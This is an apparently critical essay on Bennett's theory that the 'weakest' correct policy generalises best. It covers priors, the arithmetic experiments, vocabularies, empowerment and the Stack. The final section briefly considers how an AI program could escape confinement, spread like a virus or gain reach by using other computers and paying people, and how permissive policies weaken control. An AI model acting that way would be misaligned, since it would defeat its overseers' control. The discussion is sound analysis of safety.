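Bennett's 2023 paper also claims that no *proxy* (a quantity, such as weakness or length, that a learner uses to choose between policies) does at least as well as weakness in every task and strictly better in one. This is true under the exact definition of generalisation, but only because all proxies have the same average. A proxy that did better somewhere and worse nowhere would have a higher average, which is impossible. The same argument applies to a learner that always picks the *strongest* correct policy. Weakness is Pareto optimal in the same way that every policy is in Leike and Hutter's proof, so its Pareto optimality gives it no advantage over other proxies.

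Bennett concedes that another proxy can do better for cherry-picked pairs of child and parent, but says it must do worse over all tasks. If wrong outputs count, the two proxies do equally well over all tasks, and the choice between them depends entirely on which pairs occur.

### Why every task gets the same weight

Bennett defends the uniform prior by arguing that any other prior would mean that the environment "prefers" some goals. In his view, the environment determines what exists but is otherwise impartial.

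Impartiality in this sense does not make goals equally common. A river has no preference among goals, but the animals beside it need to find water far more often than they need to avoid it. Bennett and colleagues themselves use natural selection to determine which of an organism's outputs count as correct, so the tasks organisms face are a highly selected sample of possible tasks. Equal weights could still express a learner's ignorance of which task it will face, but they would then be an assumption about the learner, not a fact about the environment.

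Ignorance also does not determine which possibilities should have equal weight. If each pair of inputs and correct outputs is equally likely, the panel's three policies tie. If each set of correct outputs is equally likely, whatever the inputs, the policies are in the ratio three to two to one. The same difficulty arose in the corridor, where splitting "left end" into two cases changed the success rate. The correction to Bennett's proof, which groups tasks by their correct outputs, therefore changes the prior.

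A more recent paper drops the assumption of equal weights. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) claims that the weakest correct policy is Bayes optimal, meaning best on average given the learner's beliefs, when unseen requirements are *exchangeable*. Requirements are exchangeable if swapping one for another never changes the probabilities. For the coverage score, it is easy to see why this could be enough. If each of $n$ new statements is required with probability $\theta$, a policy that allows $k$ of them meets every requirement with probability

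$$(1-\theta)^{n-k}.$$

This rises with $k$ for any $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1, so weaker policies do better whether requirements are common or rare. That improves on the uniform prior, provided that allowing too much carries no penalty and the learner has no reason to expect one unseen requirement more than another. On the panel, if $\{q,a\}$ were much more likely to be required than $\{p,a\}$ or $\{p,a,s\}$, the policy $\{q,a\}$ would be the better choice despite its lower weakness.

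### Weakness against description length

Bennett offers weakness as a replacement for the *minimum description length* principle, the rule of choosing the shortest hypothesis that fits the data. In his formalism, the length of a statement is the number of facts in it. On the panel, $\{p,a\}$ and $\{q,a\}$ both have length two, so we cannot choose between them by length.

The two criteria can also lead to different policies. Bennett's published example has eleven facts and a task with two correct policies, $\{z\}$ and $\{j,k\}$, of which $\{z\}$ is shorter and $\{j,k\}$ is weaker. However, the example lists only six statements, and neither policy is among them. The definition requires every part of a statement to be a statement too, and when the missing parts are added, the two policies are no longer correct for the same task.

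A smaller example fixes this. In six states, the facts that hold are $\{x,j,k\}$, $\{j,m\}$, $\{k,n\}$, $\{j,k,t\}$, $\{j,k,u\}$ and $\{j,k,w\}$. The inputs are $\{x,j,k\}$, $\{j,m\}$ and $\{k,n\}$, and only $\{x,j,k\}$ is a correct output. The shortest correct policy is $\{x\}$, with a weakness of 4, while the weakest is $\{j,k\}$, with a weakness of 5. Bennett is therefore right that a learner who minimises length may not maximise weakness. Whether this puts the learner at a disadvantage is partly an empirical question.

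### The binary arithmetic experiments

Bennett tested the two criteria on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four of input followed by four of output. If the input bits represent two numbers of two bits each, then 10 and 11 (2 and 3) give 0101 (5) under addition. Each operation has sixteen such strings, one for each possible input.

In each trial, the program deleted the same bit position from all sixteen strings, and the task was to restore the missing bits. The program then drew a random sample of the complete strings as examples and searched for a weakest policy and a shortest policy that fitted them. Policies were propositional logic expressions built from "and", "or" and "not". A policy generalised if it reconstructed exactly the correct sixteen strings, so a single wrong addition counted as failure. This test is stricter than the coverage count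 in the proof.

The number of examples ranged from 4 to 14, with between 75 and 256 trials at each size and fewer trials at the larger sizes, which took longer to run. Bennett reports the following rates of generalisation, with 95% confidence intervals in percentage points:

| Operation | Examples | Weakest policy | Shortest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% ± 3.9 | 10% ± 3.7 |
| Addition | 10 | 27% ± 6.4 | 13% ± 4.8 |
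| Addition | 14 | 68% ± 10.6 | 24% ± 9.7 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% ± 2.6 | 1% ± 1.1 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% ± 4.5 | 8% ± 3.4 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% ± 6.1 | 21% ± 5.0 |

In Bennett's summary of these results, the weakest policies generalised at between 110% and 500% of the rate of the shortest. Both ends of that range come from the trials with six examples. The low end comes from a trial where the weakest policies succeeded 11% of the time and the shortest 10%, a difference well within the margin of error. At the high end the rates were 5% and 1%, and with at most 256 trials, 1% is only two or three successes. The trials with more examples are better evidence, and in those the weakest policies succeeded between two and nearly three times as often as the shortest.

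*A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (Bennett, 2025) describes the same figures as a "110−500% improvement", which overstates them. A policy that succeeds at 110% of another's rate is a 10% improvement, and one that succeeds at 500% of that rate is a 400% improvement. Bennett's thesis has the correct wording.

Bennett also measured what share of the correct strings each policy reconstructed, even when it missed some. With six examples of addition, the weakest policies averaged 75% and the shortest 48%. With fourteen, the figures were 98% and 91%. This measure doesn't count the wrong strings that a policy also allows, so it favors weak policies. The rates in the table don't have this bias.

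The experiments do not test the theorem, because addition and multiplication were not drawn at random from all tasks. The weakest policies may have done better because they captured the regularities of arithmetic more often. If so, the result is more interesting to people who build learning systems, because real tasks have regularities too. But it comes from two operations on very short strings in one logical language, and a different language could change which policy is shortest. For example, a single symbol for "exactly one of these" could shorten the rules for addition.

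Bennett finds further support in DeepMind's Apperception Engine, a program that infers general rules from sequences of observations. The engine uses only rules that apply to everything of a given kind, and Bennett argues that this makes its hypotheses weak and explains why they generalise so often. He notes that such rules can work only for tasks that the engine's language can describe in that way. The explanation is plausible, but he did not measure the engine's hypotheses. He also suggests that large language models may be prone to fabrication because their training minimises prediction error without maximising weakness, but he leaves this for future research to test.

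### Why short descriptions often generalise

If length has no necessary connection with generalisation, the success of Occam's razor in science and machine learning needs another explanation. Bennett gives one in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* and develops it in his thesis.

Bennett argues that every policy can take an equally simple form. In the repaired example, a vocabulary with a single fact for "$j$ and $k$ both hold" would express the same constraint with one fact instead of two. A policy's length depends on which facts the vocabulary contains, so in theory it need not correlate with generalisation.

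Bennett cites the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a region of space with a given amount of energy can hold. A body can therefore use only a finite number of forms, and it can't have a short one for everything. Processes that favour generalisation, such as natural selection, tend to use the simple forms for weak constraints, much as programmers give short commands to the operations they need most often. On this account, weakness is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes simplicity and generalisation correlate although neither causes the other.

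This would explain why short rules work well in languages that people or evolution have shaped for use, and why they need not work in a language designed to mislead, such as that of Hibbard's machine, which has a one-bit program for chess. But the shaping process matters more to this explanation than weakness does. Natural selection would give short forms to whatever constraints helped organisms survive, including strong ones. For example, a reflex that forbids nearly every response to a looming shadow is a strong constraint, yet it can be useful and simple. Showing that weakness is the common cause would require measuring the weakness and length of useful constraints separately and finding that length no longer predicts success when weakness is held constant.

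*The Wrong Razor* makes a more formal objection to Occam's razor. It claims that, for any finite set of hypotheses and any prior that gives each of them some weight, there is a code that makes the prior an Occam prior to within a factor of two. In the panel's example, Bennett's formula gives the policies $\{p,a\}$, $\{q,a\}$ and $\{p,q,a\}$ relative weights of 4, 2 and 1, or 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If their codewords are 0, 10 and 110, a prior that halves the weight for every bit gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each within a factor of two of the original. The weakest policy now also has the shortest codeword, so a learner who uses this code and follows Occam's razor will choose the same policy as one who follows Bennett's.

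## Choosing the vocabulary as well as the policy

Choosing the weakest correct policy settles what a learner should do with the vocabulary it has. To put an upper bound on intelligence in general, Bennett must also compare vocabularies, because a body that lacks the right facts may have no good policy to choose. He proposes first picking the vocabulary that leaves the most room for a weak policy, then picking the weakest correct policy in it.

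### Tasks without a vocabulary

A task written in one robot's vocabulary may make no sense in another's, for example if only one of them can turn left. Bennett therefore starts from the full vocabulary $P$, which contains every set of states and so every fact that could hold. An *uninstantiated task* is a function that takes any smaller vocabulary and returns as much of a fixed task in $P$ as that vocabulary can express.

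The panel of lights in the previous section has five states, so $P$ contains $2^5=32$ facts, counting the empty set, which never holds. The inputs are still $\{p,q\}$ and $\{r\}$. A policy that allows a statement also allows everything that contains it, so we count $\{p,q,a\}$ and all its completions in $P$ as correct. With only the five lights $p$, $q$, $r$, $a$ and $s$, the only completion of $\{p,q,a\}$ is itself, so the task is the same as the earlier one.

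Bennett compares vocabularies by a quantity he calls *utility*, which has nothing to do with an agent's preferences. The utility of a task $\gamma$ in a given vocabulary is

$$\epsilon(\gamma)=\max_{m\in\Pi_\gamma}\bigl(|E_m|-|O_\gamma|\bigr),$$

where $\Pi_\gamma$ is the set of correct policies, $|E_m|$ is the weakness of policy $m$, and $|O_\gamma|$ is the number of correct outputs. Every correct policy allows all the correct outputs, so the difference is the number of further statements that the weakest one allows. On the panel, the weakest correct policy is $\{p,a\}$, with a weakness of 3, and there is one correct output, so the utility is 2. If a task has only one correct policy and it allows nothing beyond the known outputs, the utility is 0, and a clever choice of policy gains nothing.

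Proposition 1 states the upper bound. The most intelligent choice for an uninstantiated task is a vocabulary with the highest possible utility, together with the weakest correct policy in it. The proof argues that the weakest correct policies are the most likely to generalise, and utility measures how weak they can be, so a designer should maximise utility. This relies on Bennett's earlier theorem, which holds only if allowing a wrong output carries no penalty.

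### Two more lights

Suppose an engineer adds two lights to the panel, $t=\{3\}$ and $u=\{3,5\}$.

| State | Lights that are on |
|---|---|
| 1 | p, q, a |
| 2 | p, a, s |
| 3 | q, a, t, u |
| 4 | r, a |
| 5 | u |

Neither new light can be on when $p$ and $q$ are both on, or when $r$ is on. The task therefore has the same inputs, outputs and correct policies as before, but the weaknesses have changed.

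| Correct policy | Weakness with five lights | Weakness with seven lights |
|---|---|---|
| {p,a} | 3 | 3 |
| {q,a} | 2 | 5 |
| {p,q,a} | 1 | 1 |

The policy $\{q,a\}$ now also allows $\{q,a,t\}$, $\{q,a,u\}$ and $\{q,a,t,u\}$. Bennett's rule therefore switches from $\{p,a\}$ to $\{q,a\}$, and the utility rises from 2 to 4. With $t$ alone, the two policies would tie at 3. The light $u$, which breaks the tie, differs from $t$ only in state 5, where no other light is on. If the engineer had added two lights to state 2 instead, the rule would still have chosen $\{p,a\}$.

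Utility rises with the larger vocabulary, but the learner's chance of success falls. With five lights, the best policy allows 2 of 10 new statements, which by Bennett's formula gives it a 1 in 256 chance of generalising. With seven lights, it allows 4 of 22, for a chance of 1 in 262,144. The larger vocabulary adds some tasks that the policy can cover, but far more that it can't. The formula can rank policies within one vocabulary, but Proposition 1 uses it to rank vocabularies, and here ranking them by utility gives the opposite order to ranking them by the chance of generalising.

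### Every possible fact

Bennett holds that utility is highest when the vocabulary is $P$. New facts can create new completions of a policy but never remove old ones, so if a policy stays correct, the number of statements it allows beyond the known outputs can only grow. On the panel, the full vocabulary raises the number of statements from 14 to 325,262 and the utility from 2 to 24,512.

The claim can fail when the set of correct policies changes. For example, if we remove $q$ from the panel with five lights, the body can no longer receive the input $\{p,q\}$, which leaves only the input $\{r\}$ in the task, and $\{r\}$ has no correct output. The policy $\{p\}$ is now correct because it allows no output for $\{r\}$, and its weakness is 4. The utility is therefore 4, twice what it was before $q$ was removed. Removing $q$ from the full vocabulary also raises the utility, from 24,512 to at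 least 49,024. Bennett could exclude such cases by comparing only bodies that can express every input and at least one correct output, but the definition does not require this.

Bennett calls the bound unattainable in practice because engineers can build only systems with finite vocabularies. In his thesis, he supports this with the Bekenstein bound on information. Even below that limit, too large a vocabulary could make tasks intractable. He therefore advises raising utility while keeping the vocabulary small, but he doesn't say how much extra utility would justify a larger vocabulary. In his 2025 survey, he adds that optimising hardware means searching "an infinite space of embodiments" by trial and error. Even the five-state panel has more than four billion possible vocabularies.

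The bound also has no definite value in the full vocabulary, where Bennett says utility is highest. Bennett assumes infinitely many states, so every policy made of finitely many facts has an infinite extension in that vocabulary, and all these extensions are the same size. No policy is then weaker than another, and calculating the utility means subtracting infinity from infinity.

### Is a vocabulary a fact about the body?

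A defender of Bennett could reply that adding lights changes the machine, so we should expect the best policy to change too. Unlike a reference machine, which a researcher picks, a vocabulary is supposed to consist of things a body can physically do. In Bennett's thesis, a bent knee is itself the fact that the knee is bent, not a symbol for it. A maze robot that can't turn left has no left turn in its vocabulary, however a researcher describes the robot.

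This reply works for the maze robot, but a body has many more facts than any vocabulary lists. The thesis illustrates the difficulty with a NAND gate, a chip component whose output is off only when both inputs are on. Bennett gives the gate a vocabulary of three facts: the first input is on, the second input is on, and the output is on. Any two of them can hold together but all three cannot, so the gate has seven statements. The policies "output on" and "first input on" each have a weakness of 3.

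A low voltage is as physical as a high one, so the vocabulary could also include the three facts that each wire is off. The same gate then has 21 statements. "Output on" has a weakness of 8 and "first input on" has a weakness of 7, so a learner for whom both are correct should now prefer "output on", even though the gate itself has not changed.

One way to avoid choosing a vocabulary is to include every fact about the machine, which Bennett suggests as one possible vocabulary for a computer. The weakness of a policy then depends only on how many facts it contains and how many states it is true in. With all 32 facts about the panel, $\{p,a\}$ and $\{q,a\}$ both have a weakness of 32,704, because each has two facts and is true in two states. The two policies are now tied, whereas the choice between them went one way with five lights and the other way with seven.

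But someone has to decide what counts as a state. If we distinguish a warm and a cool version of state 2, $\{p,a\}$ is true in three states and allows about one and a half times as many statements as $\{q,a\}$. If we split state 3 instead, $\{q,a\}$ allows more. With only five lights in the vocabulary, splitting states makes no difference because the same lights still come on together. A small vocabulary therefore keeps the ranking from depending on how we divide states, but the ranking then depends on which vocabulary we choose.

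The possible contents of a digital computer's memory are a reasonably natural list of its states, because engineers design the circuits so that only two ranges of voltage matter. An animal has no such list, and Bennett's formalism provides no way to determine which vocabulary is the animal's own, because he accepts any set of facts as an abstraction layer and says that the underlying states are unknowable.

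### Rating a body by what its actions can change

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed another way to rate a body in 2005. Their measure, *empowerment*, is the largest amount of information that a body's actions can send to its own later sensor readings:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(A)} I(A;S).$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions of a fixed length, $p(A)$ is a probability distribution over these sequences, $S$ is the sensor reading afterwards, and $I(A;S)$ is the mutual information between $A$ and $S$ in bits. If each sequence always leads to the same reading, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the body can produce.

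Suppose a robot on an open grid can step in four directions or stay put, and senses exactly which cell it is in. With two moves it can reach 13 cells, so its empowerment is 3.70 bits. A robot that can only step left, step right or stay can reach five cells, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. The robot bolted to the floor, which was optimal relative to its body, has an empowerment of zero.

Empowerment needs no goals and no weights on environments. It is also less sensitive than Bennett's utility to how someone lists a body's parts. A second button that does the same thing as the first adds nothing to empowerment, because it leads to no new readings. In Bennett's formalism, however, "second button pressed" would be a new fact and could make some policies weaker.

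The ranking still depends on the surroundings, the sensors and the number of moves. In a corridor one cell wide, the robot with four directions can reach no more cells than the robot with two. If both robots stand on a chessboard and sense only the colour of their square, both score 1 bit. Empowerment also doesn't measure how well a body's program uses its options, since a robot has the same empowerment even if its program never moves it. Empowerment counts useless control too, so a robot that could set its antenna to a thousand positions and sense each one would score highly without being able to fetch anything.

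*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses a related quantity to define an agent. An object is an agent if its feasible actions make some difference to outputs outside it. The definition applies within a "layer", which is set at a chosen scale and includes a way of grouping fine details into larger objects and a budget for what is feasible. This makes the choice of scale explicit, whereas Bennett lets the list of facts determine it.

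### Completing more tasks

Bennett's 2025 survey defines system A as more adaptable than system B if A completes a superset of the tasks that B completes. This comparison doesn't involve counting statements. Bennett says it also covers efficiency. This could mean that "learn chess from a hundred games" and "learn chess from a million games" count as separate tasks, so the faster learner completes both.

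The definition needs no weights because A has to complete every task that B completes, but a single exception leaves the two systems unranked. If two systems each have an independent one-half chance of completing any given task, the chance that one completes everything the other does and at least one task more is about 63% with two tasks, 11% with ten and 0.6% with twenty. Real abilities tend to go together, so the definition would rank more real pairs than this, but a longer list still makes exceptions more likely. Bennett defines artificial general intelligence as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Read strictly, this definition would exclude a machine that can't do one odd task that the scientist can.

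If every possible task counts, comparing policies by the tasks they complete is as uninformative as Pareto optimality over all computable environments. If two policies allow different outputs for some input, each completes a task that the other fails, so neither completes a superset of the other's tasks.

The comparison works better for bodies, if we judge each by what it could do with the best program for each task. If one robot can step left and right, and an otherwise identical robot can only step right, the first can complete every task the second can, and some others. A computer given more memory can still run every program it could run before. These rankings need no weights or reference machine. But they only cover cases where one body is the other with something added, so they can't rank a rat against a human if each has a sense the other lacks.

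Bennett replies differently to the worry about Pareto optimality. He argues in his thesis that Pareto optimality is trivial only if someone can change part of the system, and far from trivial for the whole system, including the environment. He is right, because Leike and Hutter's proof works by adding environments designed to favour one policy. But if there is only one environment, a Pareto optimal policy is one that does best in it, and finding one requires knowing which environment that is.

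### A stack of vocabularies

So far, a vocabulary has been something a designer picks once. The thesis treats it as the product of another layer of behaviour in *the Stack*, Bennett's name for the layers from software through hardware to physics.

A policy at one layer creates the vocabulary of the layer above. Each statement the policy allows is true in some set of states, and each different set becomes one fact in the new vocabulary. With five lights, $\{p,a\}$ allows three statements: one true in states 1 and 2, one true only in state 1, and one true only in state 2. The layer above therefore has three facts, which can't be used to refer to states 3, 4 and 5.

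With seven lights, $\{q,a\}$ allows five statements, but three of them are true only in state 3. $\{q,a\}$ also produces just three facts, so the advantage it gained from $t$ and $u$ disappears one layer up.

This is a problem for Bennett's Law of the Stack, according to which a layer can have high utility only if the policy below it is weak. The proof assumes that a policy is weaker if it produces a larger vocabulary. With seven lights, $\{t\}$ allows eight statements, all true only in state 3, so it produces a single fact. The policy $\{q,a\}$ allows only five statements but produces three facts, including that one. Both policies are correct for the task with inputs $\{q,a,t\}$ and $\{r\}$ and correct outputs $\{q,a,t\}$ and $\{q,a,t,u\}$. The assumption would hold if weakness counted statements that are true in exactly the same states as one, but that would be a different measure, under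 which $\{p,a\}$ and $\{q,a\}$ would tie.

The practical idea behind the law is easier to accept. In a typical machine learning system, training changes the model but not the layers beneath it, such as the software library and the graphics processor. In an animal, the cells and organs adapt as well. Bennett thinks this is why animals learn from fewer examples and use less energy, and recommends letting the lower layers of artificial systems adapt too.

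Bennett also compares two peacekeeping units in Bosnia in the 1990s. NORDBAT 2, whose officers could decide for themselves how to serve the mission, prevented massacres, while a Dutch force that its government micromanaged did not. The comparison illustrates what Bennett means by delegating control, but the two units differed in too many ways for it to be much evidence about intelligence.

### Where the goals come from

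Proposition 1 takes a task as given, so the optimum depends on which outputs count as correct. In the paper on computational dualism, Bennett says what counts as correct is arbitrary. In the thesis, he tries to give goals a natural source. As the world changes, some things last and others disappear, and Bennett interprets this as the environment determining what ought to exist, which he calls the "cosmic ought". Living things act to preserve themselves, so behaviour that keeps an organism alive and able to reproduce counts as correct for it.

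This account plausibly explains how organisms came to have goals. It is less convincing as an account of what ought to be, because lasting longer does not make a granite boulder better than a mouse. It also does not fix the goals of a machine, since the thesis accepts that people can build computers that optimise for any notion of correctness they can conceive of.

The cosmic ought is also hard to reconcile with the assumption that all tasks are equally likely, which Bennett keeps. He argues that selection has already determined which bodies exist, so any further weighting would be an unnecessary assumption. But a rabbit's legs can carry it towards a fox as easily as away from one, and selection favours only running away.

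### "Safer, but more limited"

Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence "will be safer, but more limited, than has been theorised". His reasons are that the bound is out of reach, that physical embodiment severely constrains what a system can do, and that researchers studying the risks have assumed computational dualism.

"More limited" is true compared with AIXI, which no computer can run, or with a body whose vocabulary contains every fact. But people have finite vocabularies too, so the bound does not show that machines will be more limited than we are. The physical limit is also extremely high. For an object with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of ten centimetres, the Bekenstein bound is about $2.6\times10^{42}$ bits, while a one-terabyte drive holds about $8\times10^{12}$.

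The 2025 survey predicts more specifically that models built mainly by adding data and computing power, such as GPT-4, struggle with novelty "and always will". GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count against extending that prediction to language models in general. Bennett could reply that the prediction doesn't cover Astra, since he already classes OpenAI's o3, an earlier model that reasons step by step, as a hybrid.

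"Safer" needs a further argument, because a limited system can still do a great deal of harm. The thesis calls the idea of superintelligent code escaping its box a myth, arguing that software is only a state of hardware and that a copy is a new instance, not the original living on. But a computer virus is also only a state of hardware. It spreads because many computers run the same instructions, and it does the same damage whether or not its copies are the same individual as the original.

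Bennett holds that thinking extends into the tools a creature uses, as when someone works out a sum with pen and paper. By the same reasoning, a program that can use other computers or pay people to run errands has more possible actions than its own hardware provides. The vocabulary that matters for safety may therefore be much larger than that of the machine the program runs on.

His recommendations for making systems more capable could also make them harder to control. The weakest correct policy forbids as little as the examples permit, but safety often depends on forbidding harmful actions that no example has covered. Delegating control carries a similar risk. The thesis warns that if there is too little control from the top, a system does not do what its owner wants, and that if the constraints are too tight for any shared policy, its parts may break away and behave like cancer cells.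 A designer therefore has to find a level of control between these extremes. Proposition 1 does not help with this because it considers only how many statements a policy allows, not whether any of them would be harmful.
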